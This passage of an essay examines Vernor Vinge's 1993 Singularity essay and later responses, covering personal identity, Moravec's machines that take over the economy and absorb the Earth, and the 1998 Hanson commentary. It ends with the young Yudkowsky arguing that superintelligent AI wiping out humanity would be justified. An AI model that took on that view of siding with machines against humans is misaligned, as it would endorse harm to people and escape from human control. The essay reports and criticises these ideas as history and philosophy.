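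Giving everyone the same amplification would prevent an elite, but Vinge thought this could also be a nightmare. He imagined an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* (1987). According to *Michael Swanwick*, a page on the science-fiction website Orion's Arm, a posthuman entity called the Comprise has absorbed the humans on Earth in the novel. Even outside the Comprise, the boundaries between people are weak. The heroine is a dead woman's recorded personality, running in the body of another woman whose own personality is starting to return, and her lover has had his mind rebuilt as a team of four.

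The Comprise includes everyone on Earth, so the objection to an elite does not apply to it. It is frightening because no separate people remain who could decide whether they like the arrangement. Vinge therefore had two opposing objections. Amplifying individuals may divide humanity into rulers and ruled, while amplification that spreads to everyone through a network may dissolve the individuals it was supposed to help.

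### The tailored Singularity

Having failed to find a safe route, Vinge set the problem of routes aside. He asked his listeners to suppose that they could tailor the Singularity and fulfil their "most extravagant hopes". He hoped for these things:

- Humans would become their own successors, and their knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred.
- The successors would treat the stay-behinds, humans who remained unaltered, with kindness.
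- There would be a golden age in which progress continued. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969 that a golden age would bring progress to an end, and Vinge expected something similar if no Singularity occurred.
- People could be immortal, or at least live as long as they could make the universe last.

Vinge's extravagant hope is rather guarded. He assumes that some injustice will occur and asks only that something temper it. Benign treatment of the stay-behinds is a "goal" that nobody in the scenario has the power to enforce. He adds that the successors might even give stay-behinds "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Earlier in the essay, he had called Asimov's willing robot slave a wonderful dream that competition would prevent. Here, the successors would only pretend to be slaves. The stay-behinds might live very well, but they would be wrong about who was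 in charge and might be unhappy to learn the truth.

The safety of the humans who remained unaltered would depend on the successors' memories. Because the successors had once been human, they would know what it is like to be weak and to fear death, which a machine built from scratch might not. This is the tailored Singularity's main advantage over an ordinary machine takeover, but the rest of Vinge's argument undermines it.

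### The tape loop and the mind that looks back

Vinge argued that a mind must grow to live indefinitely. If its capacity never increased, within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. He said the most chilling picture of this he had seen was Larry Niven's 1967 story "The Ethics of Madness". But he also asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have, looking back, with the soul it was originally.

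A fast mind would reach this problem quickly. A mind thinking a million times faster than a person would live through three thousand years in about 26 hours, and by then, on Vinge's estimate, it would be in danger of becoming a tape loop. The prisoner in his thought experiment faces the same difficulty, which may be why Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. That estimate allows more time, since three weeks would give the prisoner about 57,000 years. On either estimate, speed alone is a poor way to become immortal, because a faster mind uses up its possibilities sooner.

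The loop that Vinge feared after a few thousand years must be a matter of habit, in which a person has formed every opinion they are likely to form and goes on expressing them. His argument would fail if he meant literal repetition, which would take far longer. A machine with a fixed memory has a limited number of possible states, so if nothing from outside affects it, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But even 100 bits can be arranged in about 10^30 ways, and a machine passing through a million of them every second could run for some 40 million billion years without repeating itself. A human brain can surely store far more than 100 bits. Vinge's claim is therefore a guess about psychology, and it is untested because nobody has lived that long.

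A mind of fixed capacity might escape the loop by forgetting. It could drop its oldest memories to make room for new ones and return to interests it had forgotten. Outsiders might notice it repeating itself every few centuries, but it would not be bored. But after five thousand years it might remember nothing of its first hundred, so the original person would fade anyway, without having become something greater.

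Vinge returned to the choice in 1998, in replies to comments that Robin Hanson had collected. He could imagine living a thousand years or even ten thousand, but to live a million or a billion he would have to become "something much, much greater". He wrote "I don't object!" and explained that his point was only that immortality was not quite the goal it had seemed.

Vinge's cheerfulness is defensible. In the 1993 essay he says that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more, so the growth need not destroy anything. Adults have little in common with their two-year-old selves and remember almost nothing of that time, yet few people think of growing up as a kind of death. Philosophers disagree about whether the later being would still be the same person, and in the mid-1990s Vinge took up the question of what might survive of a person.

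The stay-behinds have more reason to worry. In the tailored Singularity, they rely on their successors' knowledge of their own human roots. But a great mind that has no sympathy even for its former self is unlikely to have much for former neighbours who chose not to change. The successors could also quickly become strange to them. A successor that ran a million times faster than a person would live through nearly three thousand years between one day's conversation with the stay-behinds and the next.

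A being that had once been human might still treat the stay-behinds well. People can be kind to animals they have little in common with, and such a being might remember its human life and keep a promise long after losing the sympathy that led to it. But the stay-behinds would then depend on the general kindness of superior minds, just as they would if those minds had never been human, and the hope that humans would be their own successors was supposed to give them more than that.

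### Selves that divide and merge

The dilemma about immortality still rests on the assumption that one mind grows or fails to grow, which Vinge thought IA would undermine. He called ego and self-awareness "the bedrock of the hardheaded rationalism of the last few centuries". He said that AI researchers were already challenging this notion, and that IA would also weaken it, through communication.

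Vinge's reasoning is roughly that people are separate partly because the links between them are so poor. A thought that involves a great deal of activity in one brain reaches another only as a few sentences, and the listener has to rebuild it from them. Strongly superhuman minds could probably communicate at many bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. At the highest rates, a mind could send part of itself instead of a description. Vinge asks what happens when pieces of ego can be copied and merged, and when a self-awareness can grow or shrink to fit the problem it is working on.

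Suppose a woman copies herself to study two subjects at once, and the two merge a month later. Both sets of memories survive, so it seems odd to say that anyone has died, though two conscious beings have become one. Now suppose two friends merge and never separate. They truly know one another, as the happiest dream promises, but neither friend still exists to enjoy the other's company.

These cases make it hard to say who receives the benefits of the tailored Singularity. A person can become their own successor only if some self persists through the change, and immortality is of doubtful value to a self that may last only until the end of a task. Vinge considered copying, merging and resizing essential to strong superhumanity, so he did not think better planning could remove them. He concluded that the Post-Human era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be".

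Vinge later returned to the subject. In 1998 he wrote that self-awareness became more diffuse and elusive the more closely he examined it, and his list of his nonfiction includes a 2012 talk called "Group Minds".

### One future from two angles

Vinge brings the two halves of the essay together in two sentences. From one angle, he writes, the future he has described looks like an old and happy dream, an endless place "where we can truly know one another" and where the deepest mysteries become clear. From another, it is "a lot like the worst case scenario" he had imagined earlier.

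Vinge does not say which earlier scenario he means. The future in which minds of human ability serve as components of larger minds fits much better than physical extinction, the obvious candidate. In the best case, too, a self can shrink to fit the nature of a problem, and a self that has shrunk to fit a problem in signal processing would be hard to tell apart from a component built for that purpose. Extinction fits less well because the tailored Singularity includes living stay-behinds, and because Vinge had said that extinction might not be the scariest possibility.

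The two futures could still differ in how the small mind came to exist and what happens to it afterwards. A volunteer might split off part of herself for an afternoon's work and take it back in the evening, whereas the component in the bad future works for as long as the larger mind needs it. This large difference depends on the part being able to return. A part that had lost all its other interests might not want to, and the larger mind might find it more useful where it was.

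Vinge then asks, "Which is the valid viewpoint?" He replies that the Post-Human era will not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame depends on isolated, unchanging minds connected by narrow links. He still thinks some notions of ethics would apply, and that the new world fits a tradition of change and cooperation that may be older than life itself. Mind and self would be far less stable, but much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, "need never be lost". He ends by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what mind becomes when it grows beyond human comprehension.

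This partly answers the question. Many moral ideas assume that people are separate and persist over time. Murder ends somebody's life, theft moves property from one owner to another, and a judge punishes the person who committed the crime. If people could keep copies of themselves, divide for a day and merge with their neighbours, it would often be unclear who had been killed, robbed or convicted. It might also make no sense to ask whether such a world was good for each individual in it.

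But this reply would also rule out one of Vinge's own judgements. The unfortunate components live in the same Post-Human era, among the same shifting minds, and Vinge readily called that prospect "pretty bad". He should withdraw that judgement if the new era is too different for good and evil, but if he keeps it, he can ask whether the best case is pretty bad too. Some of the old ethics does not depend on minds being isolated, since pain would be bad even in a mind that merged with another the next day.

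The stay-behinds are a further difficulty. They remain isolated, change slowly and communicate by speech, so the classical frame fits them just as well as it fits people now. It also fits Vinge's audience at the NASA symposium. He had just told them that they were free to set initial conditions and could make events "less inimical", but they could use that freedom only by judging, as separate people, which futures would be worse. His reply may give a merged mind a reason not to worry about its lost individuality, but it does not answer the question for anyone still deciding whether to merge.

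The consolation about knowledge, memory and thought has a similar weakness, because all three could survive in machines after every human had died. Three years later, in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) tried to show how the new world might be kind as well as strange. He described competition in which the losers continue to take part.

In 1993 Vinge had only "glimmerings" of an ethics for the new era: Good's Meta-Golden Rule about how to treat inferiors, and a possible rule for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. The two fit together better than his brief mention suggests. The bandwidth rule could determine who counts as someone else, and Good's rule would then govern how a strong mind should treat them. A person who stayed behind, connected to the successors only by speech, would clearly count as someone else and would need Good's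 rule for protection.

### What the magazine version left out

Good's rule disappeared when the essay reached a wider public later that year. Stewart Brand, guest-editing an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, had invited Vinge to write about his current views on the Singularity. Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject, which he later revised and sent in. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), describes itself as "slightly changed", but several of the changes affect the hopeful half. Vinge's 2003 notes on the magazine text reversed only some of them.

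| Passage | NASA text | Magazine text | With the 2003 notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtitle "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era" | Yes | No | No |
| Abstract asking whether people can guide events and survive | Yes | No | No |
| Asimov's willing slave as a "wonderful" dream | Yes | No | No |
| An awakened Internet as a nightmare | Yes | No | No |
| Good's Meta-Golden Rule | Twice | No | Once |
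| "Which is the valid viewpoint?" | Yes | No | No |

The magazine version's new title is arguably more accurate, since the essay never gave much advice on how to survive, but the loss of Vinge's question matters more. In the NASA text, he asks which view of the future is valid, which commits him to an answer that readers can look for. In the magazine, he goes straight from the worst case to the remark about good and evil, which now sounds like a calm correction of both views. Without Good's rule, his only example of a new ethics is the one about bandwidth, which might identify the people who stay behind as others but gives no reason to be kind to them.

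There is no sign that Vinge had changed his mind. Many of the cuts remove asides, such as a remark about whales and a reference to *Dune*, and he may have wanted a shorter article. The list of further reading still includes Swanwick's novel, although the sentence about it is gone. He also changed "a place unending" to "a time unending", which makes the happy dream sound less like heaven and more like the immortality he had just questioned. When Vinge restored Good's rule in 2003, he still called it wonderful and paradoxical and still could not find where Good had written it.

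## 1995 to 1996: what would survive of a person

In the subtitle that the magazine dropped, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", Vinge did not say who or what would do the surviving. His abstract is no clearer, since the "we" who may survive could be the species, the engineers in the audience or civilisation in general. What he wrote leaves room for at least these senses:

- Living bodies: some biological humans are still alive, in whatever condition.
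- Protected stay-behinds: unaltered humans are alive, and the minds above them treat them well.
- A continuing self: a particular person turns into something greater and is still that person afterwards.
- Lasting knowledge, memory and thought: what people knew and remembered still exists in some mind, though perhaps not a human one.

Humans in a badly run zoo would be alive but have almost no protection, and knowledge could outlast humans altogether. The hardest case is the one where everyone chooses to become a greater mind. No biological humans would remain, as in physical extinction, but whether anyone had died would depend on whether a self can continue through such a change. Vinge raised this problem in 1993 without settling it, and an interviewer pressed him on it two years later.

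### The end of Kevin Kelly

Kevin Kelly, executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, interviewed Vinge in *Singular Visionary*. Kelly first got him to discuss his old idea that other civilisations are silent because they have changed beyond recognition. Vinge said the idea had gained a lot of weight in his mind because he could see humanity becoming weird "before my very eyes".

Later Kelly asked Vinge about his dream in life. Vinge said he wanted to be a whole lot smarter and live forever, but that if he tried to define these wishes precisely, they might sound a lot like many people's idea of Hell. A mind that stayed at human capacity for ten thousand years would turn into the tape loop he had described in 1993. If the mind grew, somebody who became twice the person they are now, in intellect and emotion, might already be someone else. Somebody who became a million or a billion times bigger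 would resemble the original about as much as Kelly resembled the fertilised cell he grew from, a prospect that to Vinge was "beginning to sound like death again".

Kelly said that it sounded like birth. Vinge half agreed, but said it was still "the end of Kevin Kelly". When Kelly asked whether a zygote dies to become a person, Vinge compared a person's essence to indigo dye in a thimble, so dark that it looks black. Growing is like tipping the dye into a bathtub of water, which is still pretty blue. A few million years later the person has to expand again, which is like emptying the bath into a swimming pool, where some of the blue is still visible. Towards the end of time, it is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic Ocean.

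Vinge's comparison with a zygote doesn't quite answer whether Kelly would survive. A zygote does not die when it grows into a person, however little the two have in common. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) shows why resemblance cannot decide such cases. A Camberwell Beauty is an egg, a caterpillar, a chrysalis and then a butterfly, and it is one organism throughout. But an artist who repaints his self-portrait as a portrait of his father has destroyed the self-portrait, even though the two pictures look far more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly do. Vinge's comparison therefore shows only that the later being would be very different, and it might still be Kelly.

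Kelly's reply has its own weakness. A zygote has no plans, friends or opinions to lose as it grows, so "birth" is a good word for the arrival of a new person without the loss of an existing one. But a man in his forties has a great deal to lose, and Vinge was asking what would become of it.

### Seven molecules to the litre

A gram of indigo contains about 2.3 × 10^21 molecules. The Atlantic holds roughly 310 million cubic kilometres of water, or 3.1 × 10^20 litres, so after perfect mixing each litre would contain about seven molecules of dye. All of the dye would still exist, but nobody could see it.

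However, the ocean is a much bigger step than the growth Vinge had just described. A thimble holds about two millilitres, so a million thimblefuls would fill ten bathtubs and a billion would nearly fill an Olympic swimming pool. A mind a billion times bigger than Kelly's therefore corresponds only to the pool, where Vinge says some of the blue still shows, although a single gram would be too faint to see in that much water. Filling the Atlantic would take more than 10^23 thimblefuls. The image fits a being near the end of time better than anything a person might become in the first million years.

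It also assumes that growing means mixing. A memory depends on how its parts fit together, and a great mind could store one without spreading it thin. It could keep a complete record of Kevin Kelly in one place, like a sealed thimble in the sea. Kelly would then be intact and recognisable, but he would not have grown. If the larger mind found a use for him, he would be uncomfortably close to the human-level components in Vinge's bad future.

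Vinge described another arrangement in 1998, while discussing whether humans could understand superhumans. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect, making decisions on top of an enormous unconscious organisation. The creature would then be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition". Because most of the added capacity would lie outside the conscious self, such a being might remain Kevin Kelly for a long time. But if the part of him that gets bored were still human-sized, he would again face the problem of becoming a repeating tape loop.

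### Elina Makropulos

The philosopher Bernard Williams had set out nearly the same dilemma in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay Vinge did not include in his 1993 list of sources. Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir of life and remains forty-two years old for three hundred years. By then everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her. She is bored and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies.

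Williams thought that people are kept going by what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or to see a daughter grow up. These desires give a person a reason to be alive, whereas the desire for a comfortable old age assumes that they will be. Elina had none left. Williams concluded that an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it were clearly the same person who wants it now, and if the life bore some proper relation to their present aims in wanting to survive. A person whose character stays fixed will end up like Elina. Continual change may prevent boredom, but it leads to a future that the person's present aims give them no reason to want.

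Williams's argument about boredom is open to doubt. Some people enjoy taking the same walk every morning for fifty years, and whether three hundred years would be too many surely depends on the person. The other half of the dilemma is harder to escape, and Vinge makes it worse because he was thinking about changes of capacity, while Williams had in mind changes of character and interest, which a person can at least imagine in advance. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge had already written of people whose goals the unimproved could not understand, and nobody can look forward to achieving a goal they cannot understand.

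Growing in steps is one answer, but it does not clearly meet Williams's condition, which concerns the aims a person has now. The mind in the thimble wants to be the mind in the bath, which wants to be the mind in the pool, so nobody ever has to choose something alien. That gives Kelly a reason to take the first few steps, but no obvious reason to care about the last.

### Survival by degrees

Two relations that Parfit distinguished in "Personal Identity" (1971) describe this series precisely. Connectedness between a person's earlier and later stages consists of direct links, such as the link between an experience and a memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. It can be strong or weak. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of these links. An old woman who remembers nothing of being five is hardly connected to that child, but she is continuous with her if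 she remembers being forty, at forty remembered being ten, and at ten remembered being five.

Parfit then imagined beings with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and traits gradually fade. They could call themselves immortal, since the chain of connections never breaks. But if one of them said "I lived there once", listeners could not assume that the speaker remembered the place or had anything in common with whoever had lived there. He suggested that such beings should speak of their "earlier selves", and that people might find this natural too. He also thought connectedness mattered more to survival than continuity did. On this view, the mind in the bath would be one of Kelly's future selves, while the mind in the ocean might be only a "descendant self", as distant from him as a great-great-grandson.

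In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit noted that the philosopher David Lewis had to use Methuselah as his example of a life in which the links become weak enough to make survival questionable. The links also weaken, though less, within a normal lifetime, and Parfit argued that it need not be irrational to care less about one's distant future because fewer of one's present hopes and loves will survive into it. If so, Vinge could reasonably have a strong desire for the first thousand years of growth and almost none for the last billion.

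There may be no answer to when Kelly would end, according to Parfit's Combined Spectrum argument. In the first case, surgeons replace a few of a man's cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty, and he wakes up with a taste for acting. In each later case they replace a few more, until in the last they destroy him completely and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter. The man plainly survives the first operation but not the last. If there were always a definite answer, then somewhere in between he would have to survive one case and die in the next, though the two differed by only a few cells. Parfit found this incredible. He concluded that in the middle cases the question is empty, because anyone who knows which cells and traits carried over knows everything there is to know.

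Vinge and Kelly may have been arguing about such a case. They agreed about what would happen, but one called it an end and the other a birth. On Parfit's view, neither was mistaken, though they could still disagree about whether to want it.

Unlike the operations, growth doesn't require removing anything. Vinge had written in 1993 that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more. An enormous mind with a perfect memory might keep all its links to Kelly. He would then have survived completely if survival depends on how much of him remains, but hardly at all if it depends on what share of the new mind he makes up.

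A case in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), part of a philosophy dissertation, suggests that the share matters. A timid person with no interest in politics starts remembering giving Winston Churchill's speeches and making his wartime decisions. This person has not become Churchill, because they would interpret the memories through their own character and might draw quite different lessons from them. A vast mind that remembered being Kevin Kelly would be in much the same position. The example weakens Vinge's old consolation that memory "need never be lost", because a memory can last for ever in somebody else's mind.

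*The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* also defends growth, arguing mainly that losing links to one's earlier self matters less when the change brings a person closer to their ideal self. This argument works well for the bath, since Vinge did want to be smarter, but less well for the ocean, because nobody has an ideal that extends so far.

### Competition in which little is lost

Vinge next wrote *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* for Evolution, the 1996 British national science-fiction convention, and this time he did not try to show that the individual could survive. He offered two alternatives to the common view of evolution, in which one creature succeeds at the expense of another and the loser dies without offspring. He thought this view was limited and drawn from animals.

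The older example was bacteria. They exchange genes across a huge range of types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Vinge compared them to a library holding four billion years of such solutions, some of them in musty corners. Oxygen drove the strictly anaerobic bacteria from the open surface almost two billion years ago, but they still live in places without it. Bacteria get around antibiotics quickly, which shows how well the library works.

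His other model was the business corporation. Companies compete mainly through what they know. When one fails, very few of its people die, and their knowledge can continue elsewhere. Companies can also grow and shrink enormously, which Vinge thought gave them a capacity for complexity that bacteria lack.

Vinge pictured the Post-Human world as a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. A node would have a recognisable identity while slow links separated it from the rest, but these separations would keep changing. Large minds would form to work on complex problems, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for tasks that needed more mobility. The losers in any competition would still take part. Vinge said that people feared this era because they reasoned from how humans treat animals, as he had done three years earlier. He now thought bacteria and companies were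 much better guides. The new world would still be frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, but it "need not be one of cold extinction".

"Need not" is a modest claim. In 1998, Vinge attached the essay to his replies to commentators and presented it as a scenario, one "possible flavor of unknowability".

### Who gets to take part

Different things survive in the two models. In 1928 the bacteriologist Frederick Griffith injected mice with a harmless strain of pneumonia bacteria and a deadly strain that he had killed with heat. The mice died, and he recovered live bacteria of the deadly type from their bodies. Later work showed that the harmless bacteria had picked up genes from the dead ones. The dead strain had contributed to a later solution, as Vinge describes, but the bacteria that supplied the genes did not survive. No one knows how many kinds of anaerobic bacteria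 the oxygen wiped out, because biologists can study only the descendants of the survivors.

Companies are a more reassuring model because their employees survive, but they do so because each has a body and a life outside the company. Vinge expected the boundaries between minds to weaken, and a mind without a firm boundary is more like the company than the employee. If a competitor buys a company, keeps its patents and closes its offices, the knowledge survives but the company does not. Both models therefore support the hope that knowledge will last, but in both, a self continues only if it keeps the kind of boundary that Vinge expected to weaken.

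Vinge does not explain how a human would enter the exchange. He says that people are the most important part of the existing computer network, then describes a later one whose major players "will be as gods compared to us". It has thousands of millions of nodes, about as many as there were people alive in 1996, so perhaps he imagined that everybody would have a place in it. A person with a brain interface might have one. But a company hires people from a failed competitor for what they know, and a superhuman mind might need to learn that only once.

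Sharing among the powerful does not protect those who stay outside. Bacteria share genes freely with other bacteria, but when a mouse dies they eat it. Stay-behinds could communicate with the new minds only by speech and writing, so they would be outsiders like the mouse, and the comparison with animals that Vinge wanted to replace would still fit them. The best outcome the bacterial model offers them is that of the anaerobes, which survive in mud that their competitors cannot use.

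Absorption might still count as survival for people who do get in. Parfit considered two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious, so that one person wakes up who seems to remember both lives. Compatible tastes survive, so someone who loves Palladio and someone who loves Giotto become one person who loves both. Opposite desires of equal strength cancel out, so a Labour voter and a Conservative voter become a floating voter. Parfit thought this was neither clearly survival nor clearly death. He pointed out that many people welcome treatments that change some of their characteristics, and that the two could choose each other as carefully as people choose a husband or wife, perhaps after a "trial fusion".

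His example depends on the partners being roughly equal. If a person fused with a mind a million times larger, hardly any of the person's desires would be strong enough to change what the resulting mind did. The larger partner would wake up much as before but with some extra memories, like the timid man given Churchill's memories.

Parfit also imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, which is close to the world of Vinge's essay. After enough years, everyone alive might be a descendant self of everyone who had lived before a certain date. All of the early beings would then have survived in a sense, but in the same descendants. When one of Vinge's large minds broke up into human-sized souls, there would be no particular reason for any of them to be Kevin Kelly. Similarly, a thimble dipped back into the dyed Atlantic would come up without a single molecule of indigo about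 98 times out of 100.

### Reasons to decline

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks most people should refuse to start becoming posthuman. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he warned that the most dramatic ways of enhancing the mind could kill the people who use them. The philosopher John Danaher later asked him why a person could not become posthuman gradually, with each stage strongly linked to the one before, the way Vinge's dye moves from the thimble to the pool. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar replied that dementia can also come on gradually, and that this is no reason to accept it.

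The comparison with dementia needs further support because the growth Vinge describes adds abilities rather than removing them. Agar argues that radical enhancement also brings losses. People care about Jane Austen's novels because of what she tells them about human beings, and they love their families in distinctively human ways. A mind far above the human level might find such things worthless, or useful only for its own purposes.

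Agar's account of childhood also bears on Kelly's remark about birth. Parents stop an eight-year-old from getting married, however good the child's reasons, because the future adult will be a better judge. Most children accept this authority in a way, since they want to grow up. Agar argues that an adult who does not expect radical enhancement has no such reason to let an imagined posthuman judge a marriage or a lifelong love of Austen. He thinks it would be imprudent, given what he values, for him to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, though he does not consider either objectively inferior to humans. By the same standard, Vinge might be right to seek enhancement, since he dreamed of being a whole lot smarter. Agar also allows that risking death can be reasonable when the alternative is worse, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff.

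The philosopher and cognitive scientist Susan Schneider has raised a more basic doubt. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines somebody who adds one chip after another to their brain, and asks at what point they would stop being themselves. Parfit's answer, that there need be no exact point, works as well here as it does for the dye, but it does not address her other worry, that the result might not be conscious at all. She told Nautilus that a person who uploaded their mind to a computer would not be conscious and would not be the same person, and that uploading would be suicide. She was more careful in an interview with the journalist John Horgan, who quotes her in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* as saying that chips may turn out to be the wrong material for consciousness, in which case the most intelligent beings on Earth might experience nothing. She suspects people can eventually find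 out whether they are.

Vinge, Kelly and Parfit all discussed a later being that has experiences, and asked whose experiences those would be. If Schneider's fear is right, there would be no experiences at all. A world in which everyone had moved into silicon might still contain all human knowledge, every recorded memory and a lot of sophisticated computation, but nobody in it would experience anything, just as after physical extinction. This would be hard to detect from outside, because the machines would have people's memories and would probably report having been people.

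Agar would prefer to survive as a moderately enhanced version of himself. In Vinge's terms, he would be close to a stay-behind, and he would be safe only if the greater minds chose to leave him alone. The 1996 essay is about how those minds would treat one another and does not mention the stay-behinds.

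## 1993 to 1998: how the first readers took the two outcomes

In "The Universal Robot", his talk at the NASA symposium, Hans Moravec expected unaltered humans to live on Earth as if on a nature preserve, supported by machines in space. He described four generations of robots, about ten years apart. The first would have roughly the brain power of a reptile. The second would learn from reward and punishment like a small mammal, and the third, which could rehearse its actions in an internal simulation, might be as smart as a monkey. In the 2030s engineers would add a reasoning program, giving the fourth generation most of a human being's abilities. After about 2050, such machines and their successors could run the companies, do the research and replace people in every essential task. Moravec wrote that "meek humans would inherit the earth" while the machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

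Moravec saw this as a natural inheritance. He argued that humans pass on information through both DNA and culture, and that culture already contains far more of it. Culture has always needed living people to carry it, but a fully intelligent robot could carry it alone, so he called such machines "the children of our minds". They would learn human skills, share human goals and be shaped by human values. Biology would not be lost either, because its record would be safe "in libraries at least".

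That phrase leaves room for physical extinction. If the libraries are enough, the human line continues even if no human is alive to read them, and the extinction Vinge listed as a danger becomes something like the death of an elderly parent. But Moravec also expected the machines to compete with one another, and those that expanded fastest to become dominant. Eventually, the surviving machines would have whatever goals help a machine expand. They would keep the values their makers gave them only if those values also helped, so they might not resemble their makers for long.

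### A way off the preserve

Moravec admitted that life on the preserve might seem pointless to people who had to listen to their descendants explain great discoveries in baby talk. For anyone who wanted to join the machines, he described an operation in which the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with the brain's until they match. The surgeon then switches the program on, cuts away the tissue it has replaced and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes in a new one with a control for the speed of thought. At 10,000 times normal speed, a friend's five-second remark seems to last almost fourteen hours.

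Moravec made transcendence look less like an escape at a workshop during the symposium, which he called "Pigs in Cyberspace". He supposed that machines had turned much of the universe into computing hardware and earned their living there by trade, with memory and computing time as the necessities. He estimated that 10^15 bits would hold a human mind. The simulated body and surroundings that such a mind needs to stay sane would take about a thousand times more, and a transferred human would have to pay for that memory too. Moravec compared this person to a diver in a heavy suit, plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

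The diver could save money by giving up the simulated body, then giving up the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and then buying better ways of thinking from the machines. Moravec concluded that the mind at the end of this process "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Vinge had reached much the same conclusion about immortality, but for him the pressure to change came from boredom. In Moravec's economy, even someone happy to stay the same for ten thousand years has to change or be priced out.

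Moravec allowed a hundred atoms for each bit. At that density, about twenty tonnes of rock could store everyone alive in 1993, along with their surroundings, so machines with any affection for humanity could preserve it using very few resources. The small amount of material needed could also make it easy to get rid of human bodies. According to workshop notes by Marc Millis, a NASA engineer, Moravec imagined a bargain in which the machines get the whole Earth as raw material, including its people, and in return house human minds in an "improved" synthetic environment.

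Members of the audience argued with Vinge. Some asked why practically immortal beings would keep a survival instinct. Others wondered whether machines that could give themselves pleasure at will might lose interest in conquest, which would make them harmless.

### "We are out of the game"

On the closing panel, the moderator Geoffrey Landis asked what purpose computers would have in life once they were smarter than people. Moravec said that they would compete against each other. Vinge pointed out that Moravec hadn't said they would compete against humans. Moravec replied, "No, we are out of the game."

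He said that companies would automate until even the president and the sales force were machines. Their taxes would support everyone in retirement. At first these companies would still need human customers to earn money for land and raw materials. Later they would mostly compete for territory in space, and their dealings with people would become a tiny part of their business.

The pension is the doubtful part, because a company with a superhuman president and factories in the asteroids that no longer needs human customers has little reason to pay tax. A human government would also have no obvious way to collect it. Moravec's preserve therefore depends on the goodwill of the machines, just as the people who stay behind in Vinge's essay depend on their successors' goodwill for their safety.

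Myron Krueger, the computer artist on the March 1993 panel, doubted that machines would compete, because nothing gives a computer a drive to reproduce. He thought they might cooperate and stagnate. Vinge answered that the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a motive to make them competitive, but that this competition need not resemble competition among animals. He gave bacteria as his example, and he later built his more hopeful 1996 essay on the same comparison.

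Landis had asked how to get from where people were to where they wanted to be, and the planetary scientist Carol Stoker asked where that was. If people were going to build machines that put them out of business within fifty years, she asked, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger said that people would invent new tasks for themselves, and that it hadn't hurt them much to concede strength to the ox or arithmetic to the calculator. Moravec thought the free time would let people live as hunter-gatherers once did, but off robots instead of the fruits of the land. When Stoker asked about having infinite free time while machines were more intelligent at everything, Moravec said the machines would become part of the landscape.

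Neither man quite answered Stoker. An ox or a calculator takes over one kind of work and leaves its owner to decide what the work is for, but she was asking about machines that would also be better at deciding. Krueger had been blunter earlier, when he told an audience member that people who recognised a higher intelligence would kill it.

In his introduction to the magazine version of Vinge's essay, Stewart Brand wrote that the idea had "haunted" him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*, and that accelerating technology was already distorting human institutions and expectations.

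### Thirteen commentators

Some of the essay's keenest readers were Extropians, members of a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. They argued about the Singularity constantly on their email list. The economist Robin Hanson thought such conversations wandered too much to test the idea, and in 1998 he set up a more orderly one. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself, and Vinge replied to each. Anyone could then join a discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. The people invited to comment included I. J. Good, Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Gunther Stent, Freeman Dyson and Moravec, all of whose ideas Vinge had used in 1993, but none of them did.

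The commenters disagreed about almost everything, including whether a Singularity would happen. One writer accepted both of Vinge's uncomfortable outcomes, several thought humans might not have to face either, and a few asked whether the two were really different.

### Intelligence as the judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was eighteen and wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, accepted the possibility of human extinction. He warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". He didn't know whether a Singularity improves the race that causes it or takes it apart for spare atoms, but he wrote that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them.

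Yudkowsky had an argument for this position, which he later abandoned. He could not work out what the ultimate good was, so he looked for a goal that would be worth pursuing whatever the answer was, and he chose higher intelligence. He thought superintelligent beings would be better than people at discovering what is good, more likely to act on it, and better equipped to bring it about. Any sound objection to what they did would occur to them too, and they would stop. If they exterminated someone, they would have reasons so compelling that the victim, once raised to the same level of intelligence, would agree and "helpfully commit suicide".

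On this view, Vinge has no reason to be torn. If the new minds lift people up, that is good, and if they kill everyone, that must be good too, since the best judges chose it. Yudkowsky saw that the argument requires moral questions to have true answers. He admitted that if morality depends on the observer, he could be "suicidally wrong", though immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

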